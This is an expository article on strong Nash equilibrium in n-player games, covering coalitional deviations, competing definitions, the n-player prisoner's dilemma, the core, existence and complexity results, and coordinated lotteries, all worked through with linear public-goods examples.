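# Strong Nash equilibrium in n-player games: coalitional deviations, strictness, and when cooperation is the only such equilibrium

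## What a strong Nash equilibrium is

A strong Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no group of players can profitably change their strategies together while the others keep theirs. Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, rules out profitable changes by single players only. The stronger condition suits settings where players can talk before they act. For example, ten states drafting a treaty may find that none would gain by changing its strategy alone, but that four would gain by changing theirs together.

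Robert Aumann introduced the concept in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959). It is most relevant to cooperation problems, in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player does best individually by not cooperating. Authors have defined a profitable group deviation in at least four ways, and the choice of definition affects whether full cooperation is a strong equilibrium, how robust it is, and whether the game has any other strong equilibria.

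### Games, equilibria and efficiency

A game in strategic form has a set of players, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and a set of strategies $S_i$ for each player $i$. A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is a combination of one strategy per player, and it gives each player $i$ a payoff $u_i(s)$. Players choose without seeing one another's choices.

Four players each hold one token. A player can keep the token, which is then worth 1 to its owner, or contribute it, which gives 0.4 to each of the four players, including the contributor. This is a linear public goods game, in which each contributed token gives $m$ to every one of $n$ players. Contributing leaves the contributor worse off because $m$ is below 1, but it benefits the group because $nm$ is above 1. Some papers, such as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, instead use a multiplier between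 1 and $n$, which enlarges each contribution before all players share the result equally. This multiplier equals $nm$, which is 1.6 in the four-player example. A player's payoff in the example depends only on the player's own choice and on how many of the other three contribute.

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
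| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Each player gets 1.6 if all four contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2.2 and the three contributors get 1.2 each.

A profile $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

$$u_i(s) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } t_i \in S_i,$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the choices of everyone except $i$. A strategy is strictly dominant if it pays its user more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Keeping the token is strictly dominant in the example, since it beats contributing by 0.6 in every row of the table. A player who has a strictly dominant strategy uses it in every Nash equilibrium, so the only Nash equilibrium is the profile in which all four keep their tokens and end with 1 each.

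A profile is weakly Pareto efficient if no other profile makes every player strictly better off, and strictly Pareto efficient if no other profile makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Universal keeping fails both standards, because all four players would rather have the 1.6 they each get under full contribution. When utility is transferable (TU), meaning that players can pass payoff to one another one for one, Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, counts a profile as Pareto-optimal only if it maximises the sum of all payoffs. A profile with a lone defector is strictly Pareto efficient, because every other profile gives the defector less than 2.2. It fails the TU standard, however, because its total is 5.8, against 6.4 under full contribution. With $c$ contributors the total is $4 + 0.6c$, so only full contribution maximises it.

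### Groups that move together

A coalition is any non-empty group of players, from one player to all of them. In a coalitional deviation, the members of a coalition $S$ switch from their part of the profile, $s_S$, to another joint choice $t_S$ while all other players keep their strategies, so the new profile is $(t_S, s_{-S})$. Under Aumann's definition, as restated in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960), a profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition has a deviation that raises the payoff of all its members.

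The assumption that outsiders keep their strategies fixed is important because in life outsiders react. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, defends it for games played only once. When the same players meet repeatedly, he observes, a group may pass up a profitable move for fear of later retaliation, and his theorem on repeated games starts from this observation.

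Which coalitions may form is a separate choice. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) defines equilibrium relative to a list of permitted coalitions. If the list contains only single players, the result is the Nash equilibrium, and if it contains every coalition, the result is Aumann's strong equilibrium. Intermediate lists are also possible. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, allow coalitions of at most $k$ players, on the grounds that often only small groups can coordinate. Allowing every coalition makes the definition demanding. In the four-player example, a profile must survive 4 comparisons to be a Nash equilibrium and 65 to be a strong equilibrium. The 65 comparisons cover every way in which one of the 15 coalitions can change the choice of at least one member.

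### Four versions

In Aumann's version, $s$ is a strong equilibrium if no coalition $S$ has a deviation $t_S$ with

$$u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) > u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

Every member must gain, so a single member who would only break even is enough to stop the move. The super strong equilibrium drops that protection. It requires that no coalition have a deviation with

$$u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) \ge u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \in S, \text{ with } > \text{ for at least one.}$$

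Braggion and colleagues describe a strong equilibrium as weakly Pareto efficient for every coalition and a super strong equilibrium as strictly Pareto efficient for every coalition.

The TU strong equilibrium looks only at a coalition's total. It requires

$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) \le \sum_{i \in S} u_i(s) \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ and every } t_S \ne s_S.$$

Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, calls the same condition "sum-strong" and writes it in costs, with the inequality reversed. A TU strong equilibrium is strict if the payoff inequality holds with $<$ in place of $\le$, so that every deviation by every coalition lowers the coalition's total payoff. It is weak if some deviation leaves the deviating coalition's total payoff unchanged.

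The versions can be compared using a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, each gets 0. If both choose B, they get the payoffs given in each row below. Neither player gains by moving alone from (A, A), so it is a Nash equilibrium in every row. Whether it is also a strong Nash equilibrium under a given version depends only on the joint move to B.

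| Payoffs if both choose B | Aumann's strong | Super strong | TU strong | Strict TU strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | no | no | no | no |
| (2, 3) | yes | no | no | no |
| (1, 4) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (1, 3) | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose two players get 2 each and can deviate together. If the deviation gives them (3, 3), both gain and every version fails. At (2, 3) the first player breaks even. The super strong version fails, but Aumann's still holds because it rules out only deviations in which both gain. At (1, 4) the first player loses, so the super strong version holds too, but the version based on the total fails because the total rises from 4 to 5. At (1, 3) the total stays at 4, and only strictness fails.

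In every game, a TU strong equilibrium is super strong, a super strong equilibrium is strong in Aumann's sense, and a strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A deviation that makes every member of a coalition strictly better off also hurts no member and helps at least one, so any deviation that upsets Aumann's version also upsets the super strong one. A deviation that hurts no member and helps at least one raises the coalition's total payoff, so any deviation that upsets the super strong version also upsets the TU one. A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium because a player who could gain alone would be a coalition of one whose every member gains, and the profile would not be strong. The converses are false, since each of the last three rows of the table satisfies one version but not the next stronger one.

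In some classes of games, the different definitions of strong equilibrium coincide. In Hoefer's cost-sharing games, each player names an amount to pay towards each of several resources, and the players obtain a resource once their payments cover its cost. Every strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense is also sum-strong in these games. If a coalition could lower its combined bill, its members could split the new bill in proportion to what each of them paid before, and everyone who had paid anything would pay strictly less. Members who had paid nothing can be left out of the coalition. The strategies already let players shift costs among themselves, so assuming transferable utility does not rule out any more equilibria.

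### What a coalition can do with its total

The TU test is Aumann's test with side payments allowed inside the coalition. If a deviation raises the total payoff of a coalition $S$ by $G$, the members can agree beforehand to pay one another so that each ends with their old payoff plus $G/|S|$. In the (1, 4) row, the second player pays the first 1.5, so both finish with 2.5 and the first player now has a reason to go along.

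A coalition may include members who change nothing, because the definition requires only that $t_S$ differ from $s_S$ somewhere. These members may join because the change benefits them and they are willing to pay for it. *Stability Scores* (Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2011) contains an example. Six players each choose one of four resources, and each player's cost is the number of players on the chosen resource. (The paper's version repeats the choice twice, but one round is enough here.) Suppose players 1 and 2 share a resource, players 3 and 4 share another, and players 5 and 6 have one each. If player 1 moves to player 5's resource, player 1's cost stays at 2 and player 2's falls to 1. The pair's combined cost falls from 4 to 3, so player 2 can pay player 1 half a unit, and with that payment both are better off. The original arrangement is strong in Aumann's sense, because without payments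 no coalition can make all its members strictly better off, but it is neither super strong nor TU strong. Player 5's cost doubles, but player 5 is outside the coalition, so this loss does not rule out the deviation.

The same feature makes strictness demanding. A player who deviates must lose more than any group of beneficiaries gains, since those beneficiaries might otherwise cover the loss exactly and leave the total unchanged.

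Lotteries can partly replace payments between players as a way to share gains. In a game from Aumann's 1960 paper, the first player either ends the game at (2, 1) or lets the second player choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Suppose the first player ends the game, and the second would have picked (0, 6). Neither gains by deviating alone, and each of the other two outcomes hurts one of them, so the profile is strong if players must pick definite strategies. But if the second player may toss a fair coin, the two can both gain by deviating together to an expected (3, 3). Lotteries make no such difference in the TU versions, because a coalition's expected total from a lottery is an average of the totals from definite choices, so some definite choice does at least as well. Even for Aumann's version, Braggion and colleagues prove that the games with a strong equilibrium in which players actually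 randomise form a set of measure zero among all games, so it is natural to look for strong equilibria in definite strategies.

### Words that mislead

Papers use these terms differently. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use "strictly strong", a term that goes back at least to *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer* (1996), for the super strong version. This term concerns whether members who only break even will join a deviation. "Strict" describes an equilibrium from which every deviation makes the deviators worse off. The (1, 3) row meets the first condition but not the second. Liu and colleagues also warn that some authors use "strong" for an equilibrium in which any lone deviation strictly lowers the deviator's payoff, without considering coalitions. Fligler takes every strong equilibrium to be strict unless he says otherwise.

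"Weak" here means only non-strict. A weak TU strong equilibrium satisfies every TU comparison, with at least one tie, so it still ranks above a super strong equilibrium in the chain.

### An objection about demands

Critics find the concept too demanding. Braggion and colleagues report the complaint that it assumes players have unlimited private communication, and in many games no strong equilibrium exists. Feldman and colleagues note that super strong equilibria rarely exist even in games that have strong ones. One response is the coalition-proof equilibrium, which only has to withstand coalitional deviations that no smaller group within the coalition would in turn abandon. Other authors replace the yes-or-no test with a measure. Feldman and colleagues count the coalitions of each size that have a profitable deviation and rank profiles by these counts, starting with the smallest coalitions.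 Liu and colleagues look for the profile, or coordinated lottery over profiles, that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. If that gain is zero or less, the result is a TU strong equilibrium in a form that allows coordinated lotteries.

These weaker concepts help identify the most stable of several imperfect outcomes. For cooperation problems, strong Nash equilibrium has an advantage over them because its transferable-utility (TU) form leaves very little room for equilibria other than cooperation.

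### Why existence settles uniqueness

Let $s$ be a TU strong equilibrium. The coalition of all players is one of the coalitions in the definition, and since it has no outsiders it can move to any profile whatever. The inequality for $S = N$ therefore reads

$$\sum_{i \in N} u_i(t) \le \sum_{i \in N} u_i(s) \quad \text{for every profile } t.$$

Every TU strong equilibrium maximises the players' total payoff. Fligler derives the same condition from the bargaining argument. If another profile had a larger total, the players could sign a contract to move to it and divide the surplus so that nobody lost and somebody gained.

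If full cooperation is the only profile with the highest total, every other profile fails against the coalition of all players, so full cooperation is the only candidate. Such a game has either exactly one TU strong equilibrium or none. Proving that full cooperation passes the remaining tests therefore also proves uniqueness. In the four-player example, where the total is $4 + 0.6c$, the only candidate is full contribution.

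If full cooperation is a *strict* TU strong equilibrium, every move away from it lowers the total payoff of the coalition of all players. Full cooperation is then the only profile that maximises the total payoff, and hence the only TU strong equilibrium, strict or weak. A weak TU strong equilibrium need not be unique. In the (1, 3) row of the two-player game, (A, A) and (B, B) both have a total payoff of 4, neither player gains by deviating alone from either, and both are weak TU strong equilibria.

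The result applies only to strong equilibria, so other Nash equilibria can remain. In the (3, 3) row, (B, B) is the only TU strong equilibrium, but (A, A) is still a Nash equilibrium, and the two players could get stuck there if they had no way to switch strategies together.

Under Aumann's definition, a strong equilibrium need not maximize the total payoff, because the coalition of all players moves only if every player gains. In the (1, 4) row, the best total is 5, at (B, B), but the players would not jointly move between (A, A) and (B, B) in either direction, because the first player does better at (A, A) and the second at (B, B). Both profiles are strong in Aumann's sense, and even super strong, although the total at (A, A) is one unit lower. More generally, if all players consider a joint move from a strong equilibrium to the best profile, some player must do at least as well in the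 equilibrium as after the move. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) uses such blocking players to bound how far the total can fall short of the best one. Hoefer's cost-sharing games are again an exception. If the players were paying for a set of resources that was not the cheapest, they could all switch to the cheapest set and scale their payments down in proportion, so every strong equilibrium there has the lowest possible total cost.

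### The core

The core is an older idea of group stability from cooperative game theory, which studies how players divide payoff when they can sign binding agreements. Aumann's 1961 paper credits D. B. Gillies with the first explicit definition. The definition uses a function $v$ that assigns to each coalition the total it can obtain by itself, "regardless of what the rest of the agents do" (*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, 2025). If a division $x$ of the payoff gives each player $i$ the share $x_i$, a coalition $S$ can improve on $x$ exactly when $v(S) > \sum_{i \in S} x_i$, as *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) states for games with transferable utility. The core is the set of divisions of $v(N)$ on which no coalition can improve.

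To compute $v$ for the public goods game, we assume that outsiders contribute nothing, which is the worst they can do to a coalition of $k$ players. Each token a member contributes takes 1 from the coalition's total payoff and adds $0.4k$ to it. The total is therefore highest when all members contribute if $k \geq 3$, and when none do if $k$ is smaller.

| Size of coalition | Total if all members keep | Total if all members contribute | What it can secure |
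|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Aumann's 1961 paper distinguishes what a coalition can guarantee by choosing in advance from what it can always reach once it knows the outsiders' choice. In some games, knowing that choice lets the coalition reach more. In this game the two amounts are equal, because keeping is the outsiders' most damaging choice whatever the coalition does, and the coalition's best choice does not depend on what the outsiders do.

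The core of the example consists of all divisions of 6.4 in which each player receives between 1 and 2.8. Each player must receive at least 1 because a player can secure that much alone. No player can receive more than 2.8 because the other three would then have less than 3.6 between them and could do better by themselves. Pairs add no further condition, since a pair can secure only 2 by itself and its members already receive at least 1 each. The equal division of 1.6 each is well within these limits.

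The payoffs of a TU strong equilibrium always lie in the core. If a coalition could guarantee itself more than its equilibrium total whatever the outsiders did, it could get more against the outsiders' equilibrium strategies, and would deviate. Hoefer proves the corresponding result for cost-sharing games, so a cost-sharing game with an empty core has no strong equilibrium. Hoefer also shows that some cost-sharing games with a non-empty core have no strong equilibrium.

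In the public goods game, full contribution produces a division that is in the core, but it is not even a Nash equilibrium. Full contribution gives each player 1.6. A player who leaves the agreement can secure only 1, because the core calculation assumes that the other three may stop contributing. In the strategic game, the other three keep contributing, so the player who leaves receives 1.2 from their tokens and keeps a token worth 1, for a total of 2.2.

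## The n-player prisoner's dilemma: why no strong equilibrium exists

In the four-player example, full contribution is not a strong equilibrium because a lone player gains 0.6 by keeping the token. Zero contribution is not one either, because all four players gain 0.6 each if they contribute together. The example is an n-player prisoner's dilemma, and no game of this kind has a strong equilibrium under any of the four definitions.

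Each player in an n-player prisoner's dilemma either cooperates or defects. Defection is strictly dominant, yet every player is better off when all cooperate than when all defect. The linear public goods game meets both conditions, where contributing is cooperation and keeping is defection.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose that some profile $s$ is a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, and therefore also a Nash equilibrium. Any player who cooperates in $s$, even with a small probability, could gain by defecting for certain, so $s$ must be universal defection. But then the coalition of all players can switch to universal cooperation, which makes everyone strictly better off. This contradicts the assumption, so no strong equilibrium exists. The other three versions are more demanding than Aumann's, so no profile satisfies them either.

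The proof uses coalitions of only two sizes. If anyone cooperates, that player gains by defecting alone, so only universal defection could be an equilibrium. But all players gain by switching to cooperation together, which rules out universal defection too. The result therefore holds even if groups of intermediate size cannot form.

Under universal defection, anyone who switches to cooperation alone ends up strictly worse off, but a group may still gain by switching together. *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) uses the two-player prisoner's dilemma as its example of a game without a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by leaving the game's only Nash equilibrium together. Universal defection still meets the weaker requirement of being coalition-proof. Moreno and Wooders (1996) showed that when repeatedly deleting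 strictly dominated strategies leaves a single profile, that profile is coalition-proof.

### How large a group must be

The linear game shows exactly which groups upset which profile. Under full cooperation, each player receives $nm$. If $k$ players quit together, each of them keeps a token worth 1 and still receives $m$ from each of the $n-k$ players who continue, so the gain per member is

$$1 + (n-k)m - nm = 1 - km.$$

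Under universal defection, each player has a payoff of 1. If $k$ players start contributing together, each gives up a token and receives $m$ from each of the $k$ contributions, for a gain of $km - 1$. If $k$ players instead stop contributing together under universal contribution, each gains $1 - km$. The two gains are negatives of each other because a token's effect on the group's total does not depend on what the outsiders do.

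| Size of group in the example | Gain per member from quitting full cooperation | Gain per member from leaving universal defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Both gains change sign at $k = 1/m$, which is 2.5 in the example. Groups of one or two players therefore gain by deviating from universal cooperation, and groups of three or four gain by deviating from universal defection.

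Profiles between the two extremes are no more stable than the extremes when players can pay one another. A contributor and any other player can raise their combined payoff by 0.2 if the contributor keeps the token instead. A keeper and any two other players can raise theirs by 0.2 if the keeper contributes. So only universal defection withstands deviations by every pair, and only full contribution withstands deviations by every group of three.

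No strong equilibrium exists because both small and large groups can deviate. Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, also works with a list of permitted coalitions. In the four-player example, universal defection is the only TU equilibrium if the list contains only groups of one and two, and full contribution is the only one if it contains only groups of three and four. The second list is hard to justify, since a player who can join a group of three can usually also act alone.

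The effect of adding players depends on what happens to $m$. If $m$ stays at 0.4, three players can gain by switching together from universal defection to cooperation, even in a population of a thousand. If the total return on a token stays at 1.6 and is split among more players, the number needed for such a switch to be profitable rises with the population. With 100 players, $m$ is 0.016, so a group needs at least 63 members to gain by leaving universal defection, and groups of up to 62 gain by leaving full cooperation.

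### What existence theorems require

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. No equally general theorem holds for strong equilibria, because the prisoner's dilemma has none, so existence theorems for them need extra conditions. Nessah and Tian (2014), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, proved that a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense exists when three conditions hold.

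Two of the conditions are standard. Each player's strategy set must be compact and convex, which for a set of numbers means an interval of finite length that includes its endpoints. Each player's payoff must also be a continuous and concave function of the profile, so the payoff at the average of two profiles is at least the average of the payoffs at those profiles.

The third condition, coalition consistency, does most of the work. It gives each coalition $S$ a set of weights $w^S$, one for each member. For every profile $x$, there must then be a single profile $z$ that gives each coalition its best weighted total against the outsiders' choices in $x$:

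$$z_S \text{ maximises } \sum_{i \in S} w_i^S \, u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) \text{ over all joint choices } y_S, \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

In other words, what a player would choose alone must match what that player would choose as a member of every group.

If a profile $x$ serves as its own $z$, it is a strong equilibrium, because a deviation that helped every member of $S$ would raise the coalition's weighted total, which $x_S$ already maximises. Under the two standard conditions, the suitable profiles $z$ for each $x$ form a convex set that varies continuously enough with $x$ for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply, so some $x$ is its own $z$.

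Nessah and Tian give a two-player game in which coalition consistency fails. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are

$$u_1 = -x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad u_2 = 2x_1 - x_2.$$

Each unit a player gives costs the giver 1 and brings the other player 2. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), where both get 0, while at (1, 1) both get 1. The strategy sets are compact and convex, and the payoffs are continuous and concave, so only consistency can fail. Player 1 alone would always choose 0, and so would player 2, so $z$ would have to be (0, 0). The pair would have to choose (0, 0) as well. Its weighted total is

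$$(2w_2 - w_1)\,x_1 + (2w_1 - w_2)\,x_2,$$

which is highest at (0, 0) only if $w_1 \ge 2w_2$ and $w_2 \ge 2w_1$. Two non-negative weights can satisfy both inequalities only if both are zero, so no weights make the pair's choice match the individual choices.

This game is a linear public goods game. With $m = 2/3$ and two players who may each contribute any fraction of one token, player 1's payoff is $1 + \tfrac{1}{3}(-x_1 + 2x_2)$, which is Nessah and Tian's payoff on a different scale. Consistency fails for the same reason in every linear public goods game. Each player alone does best by contributing nothing, so consistency requires weights on the players' payoffs under which the coalition of all players also does best by contributing nothing. Each player's weight must then be at least $m$ times the sum of all the weights. Adding these inequalities over the $n$ players shows that the sum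 must be at least $nm$ times itself, which is impossible when $nm > 1$.

The conditions can hold in games where players affect one another's payoffs. Suppose player 1 chooses a number between 1/3 and 2, player 2 chooses one between 3/4 and 2, and the payoffs are $u_1 = -x_1^2 + x_2 + 1$ and $u_2 = x_1 - x_2^2 + 1$. Each player acting alone picks the lowest number allowed, which gives the profile (1/3, 3/4). This profile also maximizes $0.6u_1 + 0.4u_2$, so it is a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense. The TU version corresponds to equal weights, under which the pair would raise $x_1$ to 1/2. Player 2 would gain about 0.17 and player 1 would lose about 0.14, so player 2 could cover the loss, and the profile is not TU strong.

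Later results cover more games but still require a condition of this kind. Liu (2024), in *Variational inequalities, Ky Fan minimax inequality, and strong nash equilibria*, extends Nessah and Tian's theorem to games in which the others' choices can restrict a player's available strategies, and adds conditions under which the strong equilibrium is unique. Laraki's existence conditions combine a weaker form of concavity with balancedness, a requirement from the theory of the core that limits what overlapping coalitions can obtain.

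### Randomising and the difficulty of deciding

Nash's theorem depends on letting players randomise, since games such as matching pennies have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Randomising does not give the prisoner's dilemma a strong equilibrium, because the impossibility proof already covers players who randomise. The measure-zero result of Braggion and colleagues, mentioned earlier, implies that randomising hardly ever produces a strong equilibrium in other games either.

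That result rests on a theorem about two players who both randomise in a strong equilibrium. When plotted, the payoff pairs of all the outcomes that can occur must lie on a single straight line that slopes downwards or is horizontal or vertical. In any Nash equilibrium, a player who randomises is indifferent among the strategies in use, so each player can shift a little probability between them with almost no loss. If each could help the other by such a shift, both could shift at once and gain, which a strong equilibrium rules out. At least one player must therefore be unable to help the other, and Braggion and colleagues show that this forces the payoffs onto a line.

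Almost any small change to payoffs that fall exactly on a line moves them off it, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs has probability zero of having such an equilibrium. The published version by Braggion and colleagues extends this result to more than two players and requires only that no single player or pair can profitably deviate.

With three players, the payoffs need not lie on a line. In one of Braggion and colleagues' games, each of three players has two actions. Six of the eight outcomes pay 2 to one player and nothing to the others, and the other two pay nothing. If each player tosses a fair coin, each expects 0.5, and no coalition can change its members' separate lotteries in a way that helps one member without hurting another. This is a super strong equilibrium, even though everyone gets nothing a quarter of the time. It is not TU strong, because the expected total is 1.5 and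 the players could pick an outcome with a total of 2 and share it.

Checking a proposed strong equilibrium is harder than checking a Nash equilibrium, where it is enough to compare each player's payoff with the payoffs from that player's pure strategies. Gatti and colleagues give a two-player game in which this shortcut fails for groups. One Nash equilibrium gives each player 1, and no pair of pure strategies gives both players more than 1, but both do better if each randomises equally between two other actions. They nevertheless found a method that checks a given profile in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, though the running time rises steeply with that number. The method tests each coalition in turn, using the fact that a coalition with a profitable deviation also has one in which each member randomises over only a few actions.

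Gatti and colleagues concluded that deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, found a gap in this argument. A game may have strong equilibria only at irrational probabilities, and even rational ones might take exponentially many digits to write out. Berthelsen and Hansen proved that with three or more players the problem is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class includes all of NP, but whether it is larger is unknown. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists strong Nash equilibrium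 among them. Berthelsen and Hansen left open the case of three-player games in which the payoffs always sum to zero.

These are worst-case results, and typical games are easier. For two players, Braggion and colleagues first test every pure-strategy profile and begin the slow search for mixed equilibria only if some payoff pairs are collinear. After small random changes to the payoffs, the probability of this is zero, so the expected running time is polynomial. A prisoner's dilemma needs no search, because strict dominance makes universal defection the only Nash equilibrium and all players would gain by cooperating together.

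### Coordinated lotteries

Players who randomise separately cannot coordinate, but a mediator can coordinate them by drawing a whole profile from a lottery that everyone knows. Liu and colleagues prove that this does not produce a strong equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In their game, two cooperators get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. If the lottery ever tells a player to cooperate, that player gains by always defecting instead. If it never does, both players always defect, and they would each gain 0.4 by cooperating together. The same argument works for any number of players.

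Their alternative, mentioned earlier, is called the minimum average-strong equilibrium. For a lottery $\pi$ over profiles, the largest average gain per member that any coalition can expect from a deviation is

$$G(\pi) = \max_{S,\, t_S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) - u_i(s)\big],$$

and the equilibrium is a lottery that makes $G(\pi)$ as small as possible. In a finite game, such a lottery always exists, because $G$ is continuous and the set of lotteries is compact.

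Finding a strong equilibrium is NP-hard in large games with compactly described payoffs, and the problem stays NP-hard even if only single players may deviate. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is efficient when each player's payoff depends on few other players. Contributions to a public good affect everyone, which is the worst case for their algorithm, but the linear game is simple enough to solve by hand.

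### The smallest possible gain in the linear game

Let $q_i$ be the probability that player $i$ contributes under the lottery, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these probabilities. The linear game has a lottery for which the largest average gain is

$$G^* = \frac{(1-m)(nm-1)}{m(n-1)},$$

and no lottery achieves a smaller one.

The lower bound needs only lone players and the coalition of all players. A player who decides always to keep gains $1-m$ whenever the lottery would have called for a contribution, so the expected gain is $(1-m)q_i$. At least one player has $q_i \ge \bar q$, and therefore

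$$G \ge (1-m)\,\bar q.$$

If all players decide always to contribute, each of the tokens that they would otherwise have kept adds $nm-1$ to the total payoff. On average there are $n(1-\bar q)$ such tokens, so the gain per player gives

$$G \ge (nm-1)(1-\bar q).$$

A lottery with more cooperation raises the first bound and lowers the second. To combine them, multiply the first by $nm-1$ and the second by $1-m$, then add. The terms in $\bar q$ cancel, which leaves

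$$\big[(nm-1) + (1-m)\big]\,G \ge (1-m)(nm-1).$$

The bracket equals $m(n-1)$, and dividing by it gives $G \ge G^*$.

The bound is reached when every player contributes with probability $q^* = (nm-1)/(m(n-1))$. A group of $k < 1/m$ players then gains most by keeping all its tokens, which earns each member an extra $(1-km)q^*$. A larger group gains most by contributing all its tokens, which earns each member an extra $(km-1)(1-q^*)$. The first gain is largest at $k=1$ and the second at $k=n$, and both maxima equal $G^*$.

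In the running example, $q^*$ is 0.5 and $G^*$ is 0.3. One way to achieve this is to toss a fair coin between full cooperation and full defection. Each player expects 1.3 under this lottery, compared with 1.6 under full cooperation and 1 under universal defection. A lone player who always keeps expects to gain 0.3, as does each player if all four always contribute. The best deviations by groups of two or three gain only 0.1 per member.

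The lottery halves the gain from deviating, to 0.3, only if players must choose their deviation before they learn how the coin fell. After the toss, a lone defector still gains 0.6 if the coin calls for cooperation, and all four players gain 0.6 each by cooperating if it calls for defection.

The shared coin is also unnecessary in the linear game, because each player's gain from deviating depends only on that player's own probability of contributing, so four separate fair coins do just as well. Coordination matters when the temptation to defect depends on what others do, as it does in Liu and colleagues' two-player game. The largest average gain from deviating in that game is 0.2 when a shared coin chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and 0.15 when the players toss separate fair coins. The minimum is 0.1, which the players reach by tossing a coin to decide which of them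 defects while the other cooperates, so the most stable lottery never produces mutual cooperation.

The measure also behaves oddly in large groups. With 100 players and $m$ at 0.4, the best lottery has each player contribute with probability 0.985, which is close to full cooperation. The lottery must make universal defection rare because all 100 players could gain 39 each by abandoning it together. A lone defector still gains 0.59, almost the full 0.6 available under full cooperation. The measure treats a deviation by 100 players as no harder to organise than a deviation by one, although the lone deviation is more likely in practice.

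Liu and colleagues also use their method to find the highest total payoff possible when no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. In the running example, this limit means that nobody can contribute with a probability above $\varepsilon/0.6$, so the highest expected total is $4 + 4\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.6. The total is 4 when $\varepsilon = 0$, the same as under universal defection, and 5.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. It reaches 6.4, the total when everyone contributes, only if each player could gain 0.6 by defecting.

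## A three-player game in which pairs upset the only Nash equilibrium

Fligler gives a three-player game in which cooperating is every player's dominant strategy and full cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no player can gain by defecting alone, and no joint change of strategy can make all three better off. Full cooperation is still not a strong equilibrium, because any two players gain by defecting together.

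### The game

Each of the three players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are symmetric. Fligler derives them from another game by subtracting 2 from each defector's payoff.

| Others who defect | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating gives a player a higher payoff in every row, by 7, 1 and 1, so it is strictly dominant and full cooperation, with payoffs (8, 8, 8), is the only Nash equilibrium. It also has the highest total payoff, 24, compared with 21 if one player defects, 19 if two do and 0 if all three do.

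If players 1 and 2 defect together while player 3 cooperates, players 1 and 2 each get 9 instead of 8, and player 3 gets 1 instead of 8. Both defectors strictly gain, so full cooperation is not a strong equilibrium even under Aumann's version, the least demanding of the four. Every strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, and full cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium here, so the game has no strong equilibrium under any of the four versions.

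No other deviation from full cooperation is profitable. A lone defector's payoff falls from 8 to 1. If only one member of a pair defects, the pair's total falls from 16 to 11, and all three players together cannot get a total above 24.

The assumption that outsiders keep their strategies is realistic here, because player 3's best reply to the pair's defection is to keep cooperating, which yields 1 instead of 0. Player 3 would do better to make the pair an offer beforehand. The pair gains only 2 in total by defecting, while player 3 loses 7, so offering each of them slightly more than 1 to cooperate would leave all three better off than if the pair defected. The definition of a strong equilibrium does not allow for such offers.

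### Why the two-player rule fails

With two players, every efficient Nash equilibrium is strong. Neither player can gain by deviating alone because the profile is a Nash equilibrium, and the pair, the only other coalition, cannot gain because the profile is efficient. Weak Pareto efficiency gives Aumann's version of strong equilibrium, strict Pareto efficiency gives the super strong version, and the highest total payoff gives the TU version.

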